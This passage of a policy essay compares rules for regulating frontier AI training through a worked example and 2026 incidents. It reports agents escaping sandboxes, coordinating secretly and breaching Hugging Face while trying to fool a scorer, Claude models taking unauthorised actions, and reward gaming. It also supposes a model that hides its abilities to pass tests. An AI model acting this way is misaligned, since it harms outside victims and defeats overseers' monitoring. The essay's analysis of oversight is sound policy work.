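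Independent evaluators would stop one office from controlling all the evidence. Fathom supports a competitive market of verifiers, whose licences the government could revoke if their work proved unreliable. How well this works depends largely on who picks the verifiers. Suppose there are five, each of which misses a dangerous model 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. If a developer can try all five and needs only one approval, a dangerous model has a 67% chance of being approved (1 − 0.8⁵). If the government assigns two verifiers at random and both must approve, the chance is 4%.

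According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk (2026), the FRONTIER Act as introduced would also shield verifiers from most lawsuits, except for some claims of death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would exempt their assessment reports to the government from public-records requests. Some secrecy protects trade secrets and security, but if outsiders can neither sue a careless verifier nor read its reports, they depend almost entirely on the government to notice poor work.

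Expiry dates are the most classically liberal of these limits, since they put the burden on whoever wants to keep a law. The FRONTIER Act developed from Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 discussion draft, which would have ended its transparency and audit rules after three years unless Congress renewed them. The Hawley and Blumenthal programme would end after seven years. If the danger turned out to be small, the rules would lapse without anyone having to assemble a majority to repeal them.

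But Congress often fails to pass bills for reasons unrelated to their merits. With a 60-vote requirement in the Senate, 41 senators could let a safety law lapse even if the evidence of danger had grown stronger. A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring a renewal vote well before the expiry date, along with a public report on what the regulator had stopped and allowed and how long each decision took.

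## A frontier training run under each rule

Suppose a company plans to spend a year building a model more capable than any before it. It will start pretraining in January and reinforcement learning with tools in June, let its employees use the model from September, and release it in December. How the year goes depends on which of three rules is in force.

Under the presumption of liberty, the company may go ahead at every stage but must pay afterwards for any harm it causes. The state can stop it only by proving to a court that serious harm is coming. Under a reversed burden, the company may not start pretraining until it has shown a regulator that the risk is acceptable, and it needs new approval before each later stage.

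Under a conditional rule, the company may go ahead until a stated trigger shifts the burden of proof to the company. The trigger could be a capability level, such as the ability to break into well-protected computers without help, or an incident, such as a model getting internet access that its developer had denied it. The company must then stop until it has shown that its safeguards are adequate.

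### The run stage by stage

Before January, everyone is arguing from earlier models and forecasts. Under the presumption of liberty, critics have to show that the model is dangerous. They can't do that for a model that doesn't exist yet, so the run begins, and the only possible error is a missed danger. Under the reversed burden, the run doesn't start unless the company can show that its containment and stopping points would cope with whatever the run produces. If most runs are safe, most decisions not to start will be false alarms.

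The conditional rule also lets the run begin, unless an earlier model has reached the capability level that triggers the burden. A new model is normally at least as capable as the one before it, so once a company's models have passed that level, each later run starts with the burden on the company. Unless legislators keep raising the level, the conditional rule gradually turns into a reversed burden. OpenAI is already in this position under its own policy. On September 1, 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for hacking, which requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

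By spring, engineers can test saved copies of the model. The copies have no tools yet, so the main danger is that somebody steals them. Under the reversed burden, the company must show that its security is good enough. It can test this by attacking its own systems, so a false alarm is less likely than it was in the planning stage. Under the other two rules, training continues unless someone shows a danger, so the more likely error is to miss one. The conditional rule requires engineers to test the copies for the triggering ability, but these early tests may miss it.

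In June, the model starts to act, and the company's logs record what it tries to do. Under the presumption of liberty, the company decides how closely to read them, and outsiders may learn nothing until they are harmed. Under the reversed burden, the company must use evidence from smaller runs and from attacks on its own sandbox to show that the containment will hold until the next checkpoint. If it can't, training stops, even though the model might never have tried to get out. The conditional rule works only if somebody inside the company notices the trigger and reports it, so the rule has to include a duty to monitor. Even with that duty, until the trigger occurs, the rule is more likely to miss a danger than to stop a safe run.

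From September, employees give the model practical work, which may include helping to build its successor. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, the technology writer Ben Lorica (2026) considers it practical in principle to require companies to evaluate internal models before using them this way, but he asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough. The company does both under the presumption of liberty, and the regulator does both under the reversed burden. Under the conditional rule, the company does both until the trigger is met, and the regulator does afterwards. If the logs are inconclusive, employees keep using the model under the first rule and lose access to it under the second, so each rule's more likely error is the same as in June.

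By December, the company has more evidence than at any earlier stage, so it has its best chance of meeting a reversed burden and a false alarm is least likely. If the evidence is still inconclusive, the presumption of liberty lets the company release the model to the public. The conditional rule also allows release if no trigger has been met, but blocks it if one has.

### A safe model and a dangerous one

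Now run the example twice. The first time, the model is safe. The second time, it will try to escape and cause a catastrophe, but it recognises tests and passes them all. These are the assumptions, all of them invented:

1. Approvals delay a safe model by six months under the reversed burden. Under the conditional rule, it passes the capability level and loses about five weeks.
2. A dangerous model gets past the protections a company would choose for itself half the time. It gets past the stronger ones a regulator would insist on only a tenth of the time.
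3. Under the conditional rule, a dangerous model hides its abilities well enough to avoid the trigger 30% of the time, and the company then keeps its ordinary protections.

Under the conditional rule, the chance that a dangerous model causes a catastrophe is therefore 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50%, or 22%. The last column of the table uses the earlier units, in which a catastrophe counts as a loss of 500, stopping a safe run for good as a loss of 1, and a year's delay as a loss of 0.1.

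| Rule | Safe model | Dangerous model that passes its tests | Expected loss if the chance of danger is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of liberty | On time | 50% chance of catastrophe | 2.50 |
| Conditional rule | Five weeks late | 22% chance of catastrophe | 1.11 |
| Reversed burden | Six months late | 10% chance of catastrophe | 0.55 |

The tests don't change the outcome for the dangerous model, because it passes them under every rule. The reversed burden helps only because the company has to build stronger containment to get approval. A regulator that approved runs on test results alone would delay safe models by six months and prevent no more catastrophes than the presumption of liberty does.

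The best rule depends on how likely danger is. With these figures, the presumption of liberty has the lowest expected loss if the chance of danger is below about 0.007%. The conditional rule is best from there to about 0.07%, and the reversed burden is best above that. If the regulator also permanently refused a fifth of all runs, safe or not, the conditional rule would be best up to about 0.3%. Other assumptions would move these boundaries, and a conditional rule whose trigger rarely caught dangerous models might never be best.

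### Who decides whether the trigger has gone off

A conditional rule needs a second burden of proof for disputes about whether its trigger has been met. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It slowed development and strengthened its safeguards because of this doubt, which in effect put the burden on anyone who thought Astra was below the level. If OpenAI had waited for evidence that Astra was above it, the work might have continued under lighter safeguards until September. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

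Incidents are easier to recognise than capability levels, but a legislature has to choose how serious an incident must be to stop work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched records of its recent internal tests and found several mistakes in how it had set up its sandboxes. Its models had used these mistakes, but without compromising anything outside the sandboxes. A trigger that counted every such mistake might stop work constantly, while one that required serious harm would go off too late.

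The law also has to specify what the company must show before it restarts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would deal with the cause. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI's pause in September lasted 11 days.

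A waiting period is a milder measure. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, although he recommended 60 to 90 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström calls the shorter period hopelessly inadequate. However long it is, a waiting period does not shift the burden of proof, because the developer may go ahead when it ends regardless of what anyone has learned. It gives people time to find evidence, but the evidence is useful mainly if somebody has the power to act on it.

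### The breaches and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, copies that work through long tasks on their own, and left out some of the safeguards on the models its customers use so that the results would show the models' full ability. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated what the agents did (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, discovered a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

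OpenAI's agents broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data, though no person had told them to. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete properly, and they were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. They were trying to defeat a check that the scorer didn't make. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed came from that group.

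There had been several warnings. Agents got onto the internet without permission on May 26, and one OpenAI team noticed this kind of activity around then. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue. On July 5, they found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests on July 7. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

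The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

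That announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, it reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. An outside organisation was testing the models, which had been told they had no internet access. A mistake in the organisation's setup had left them connected, so they didn't have to escape to reach those systems. Anthropic suspects that the models found reasons to go on believing they were in a simulation. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model, which it had deliberately given internet access, had taken unauthorised actions during a test.

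Both companies stopped some of their work in 2026, before or after these events:

| When | Company | What it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | A training run in which the model had begun to game its rewards | Discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement learning tasks | Resumed after about a month of repairs |
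| July 20–25 | OpenAI | The hacking test, then all training and use of the model mainly responsible | Locked the model away |
| August | Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models and some riskier training | Resumed the tests and most of the training by August 31 |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Resumed after two weeks, but kept its largest planned run on hold |
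| September 20 | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Resumed on October 1 |
| November | Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model | Postponed it to January at the earliest |

Amodei says no incident prompted the November delay. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the company's original schedule. But Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

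### What each rule would have caught

OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove the attack, so a rule that applied only at release would never have covered it. The power to block unsafe models that Stan describes in the Senate draft is one such rule. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. Even a careful product review might have cleared it, because reviewers would have tested it with its usual safeguards. OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to break into systems during this kind of test when they had ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software.

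A release rule could make such breaches more common. OpenAI runs these tests to decide which safeguards a product needs, so a law that demanded more evidence at release would lead developers to run more of them. Anthropic's breaches also happened during tests, which were run by the kind of outside evaluators that many safety proposals depend on. A law that requires dangerous tests should also regulate how developers and evaluators run them.

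Anthropic's draft bill would let the government act only against imminent, catastrophic risks, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). The attack would almost certainly not have met that standard. OpenAI's account describes stolen credentials and a limited amount of private data, well short of the deaths or damage the draft requires. In June, the government would have had to persuade a judge that the agents were about to cause a disaster, though their first messages to each other had asked for a missing file. The government also wouldn't have known about those messages, because only OpenAI had seen them.

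A regulator deciding on prior approval probably wouldn't have foreseen this particular failure. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and considered it sound, and the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. The regulator could have asked for monitoring of every test, so that someone would notice an escape however it happened. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is generous, since engineers improved the monitors after studying the attack.

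A regulator probably wouldn't have thought to ask, either. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on training runs and models in internal use, which it considered the riskiest work, and Anthropic admits that its security effort in the spring missed evaluations. A regulator who relied on the same experts might well have overlooked the same risks. It would have had a better chance with Anthropic's incidents, because someone only had to check that the internet was disconnected.

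A conditional rule would have done better, but only with the right trigger. A rule triggered at the Critical level would not have covered the model behind the attack, because OpenAI had not placed it at that level. Astra, which later reached Critical, was not involved. Wijk and colleagues found that agents working together achieved things none of them could have done alone, so testing agents one at a time may underestimate what a thousand can do together.

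Unauthorised internet access would have been a much better trigger. It happened more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the June 27 alarm came two weeks before the attack. But the staff who investigated in June used their discretion to let the test continue, and the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't understand the significance of what others had seen, so the trigger would have helped only if it had stopped the work automatically.

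OpenAI has since adopted something close to this. When its monitors raise the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Work continues by default, but after such an alert, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to carry on. Staff had confirmed that the activity in the June test was real, so under this rule they would have had to stop the test if the alarm had been serious enough.

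The presumption of liberty did not prevent the breach, but its remedy, suing for damages, might have worked afterwards. Hugging Face is an identifiable victim, and OpenAI can pay for damage on this scale. Hugging Face's own investigation had found traces of an OpenAI system, so it might eventually have identified OpenAI as responsible. Other victims may depend more on disclosure. The Straits Times reported that by October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of them might otherwise never have known whom to sue.

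### Two readings of the same summer

A classical liberal can say that the companies behaved much as the presumption of liberty predicts. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and told the public a day later. It let outside investigators read more than a thousand transcripts, published what went wrong, and interrupted valuable training runs without a court order. Its candour led a competitor to find problems of its own. Everyone learned that agents can cooperate in ways their developers never planned, a possibility no regulator had known to ask about.

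On this reading, a harsher law could have made things worse, because developers who expect punishment have a reason to keep quiet. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

Someone who favours a reversed burden can answer that OpenAI didn't stop the attack. Most of the activity had ended by July 13, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. Anthropic found its own breaches only after another company's disclosure prompted it to check. It later admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us" of misbehaviour this severe, so this was a real, if much less harmful, case of a dangerous model passing its tests.

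The investigators' worry about discouraging companies also supports this side. They say it affected some of their decisions during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI set the scope of their work, excluded its own handling of the incident, and could remove confidential information. Investigators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

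The dates support the second reading. OpenAI had enough information to stop the tests weeks before anyone outside was harmed, and nothing required it to. The first reading is more accurate about what happened after July 20, when both companies voluntarily took expensive precautions. But OpenAI alone decided when its precautions were good enough. Its agents had reached the internet during the security exercises before the October restart. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A regulator might also have asked about routes that were harder to exploit.

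These events are better evidence for an incident trigger that companies can't waive than for approval before training. They don't show how many safe runs a licensing system would have stopped. An incident trigger also depends on a small incident coming before a large one. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

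### Developers abroad

A country can't easily enforce any of these rules on foreign developers, so it also has to consider how each rule affects its own companies while foreign ones keep training models.

The presumption of liberty doesn't delay domestic companies. Even Amodei, who argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). But a lead helps little if a rival can steal the model. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies. If so, a training run in the United States may also give China a better model, and halting the run would reduce the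 danger from abroad. Liability offers little protection against foreign developers either, since a court may be unable to collect damages from a company with no assets in the country.

A reversed burden slows domestic companies but not their foreign rivals, who can then catch up. Suppose American companies are six months ahead. The approvals in the example would use up the whole lead, while the conditional rule's five-week pause would use about a fifth of it. A regulator could also require foreign companies to show that their models are safe before selling them in the country, and these companies would have a strong reason to comply if the market were large. But this rule would apply only to released models, so it would not cover a model that its developer used only internally, such as the one behind the July attack.

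Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries probably need an agreement. He proposes that the United States pause immediately to show it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. A classical liberal would object that the pause stops companies without evidence against any particular run. The pause would also use up some of the lead, with no guarantee that China would agree.

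A conditional rule can sometimes help both at home and abroad. Wiblin suggests that Congress could require companies to fix their security against theft before they train more powerful models. The companies would bear the burden of proof, but they could test the claim they had to prove, and better security would help protect their lead.

Two governments might also agree to halt training at the same trigger, even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Each would need to know when the other's companies had reached that trigger. In May, some OpenAI employees saw agents breaking out of their restrictions, but the leaders who had to respond in July still didn't understand what was happening. A foreign inspector without access to the company's logs would have been even less likely to understand it.
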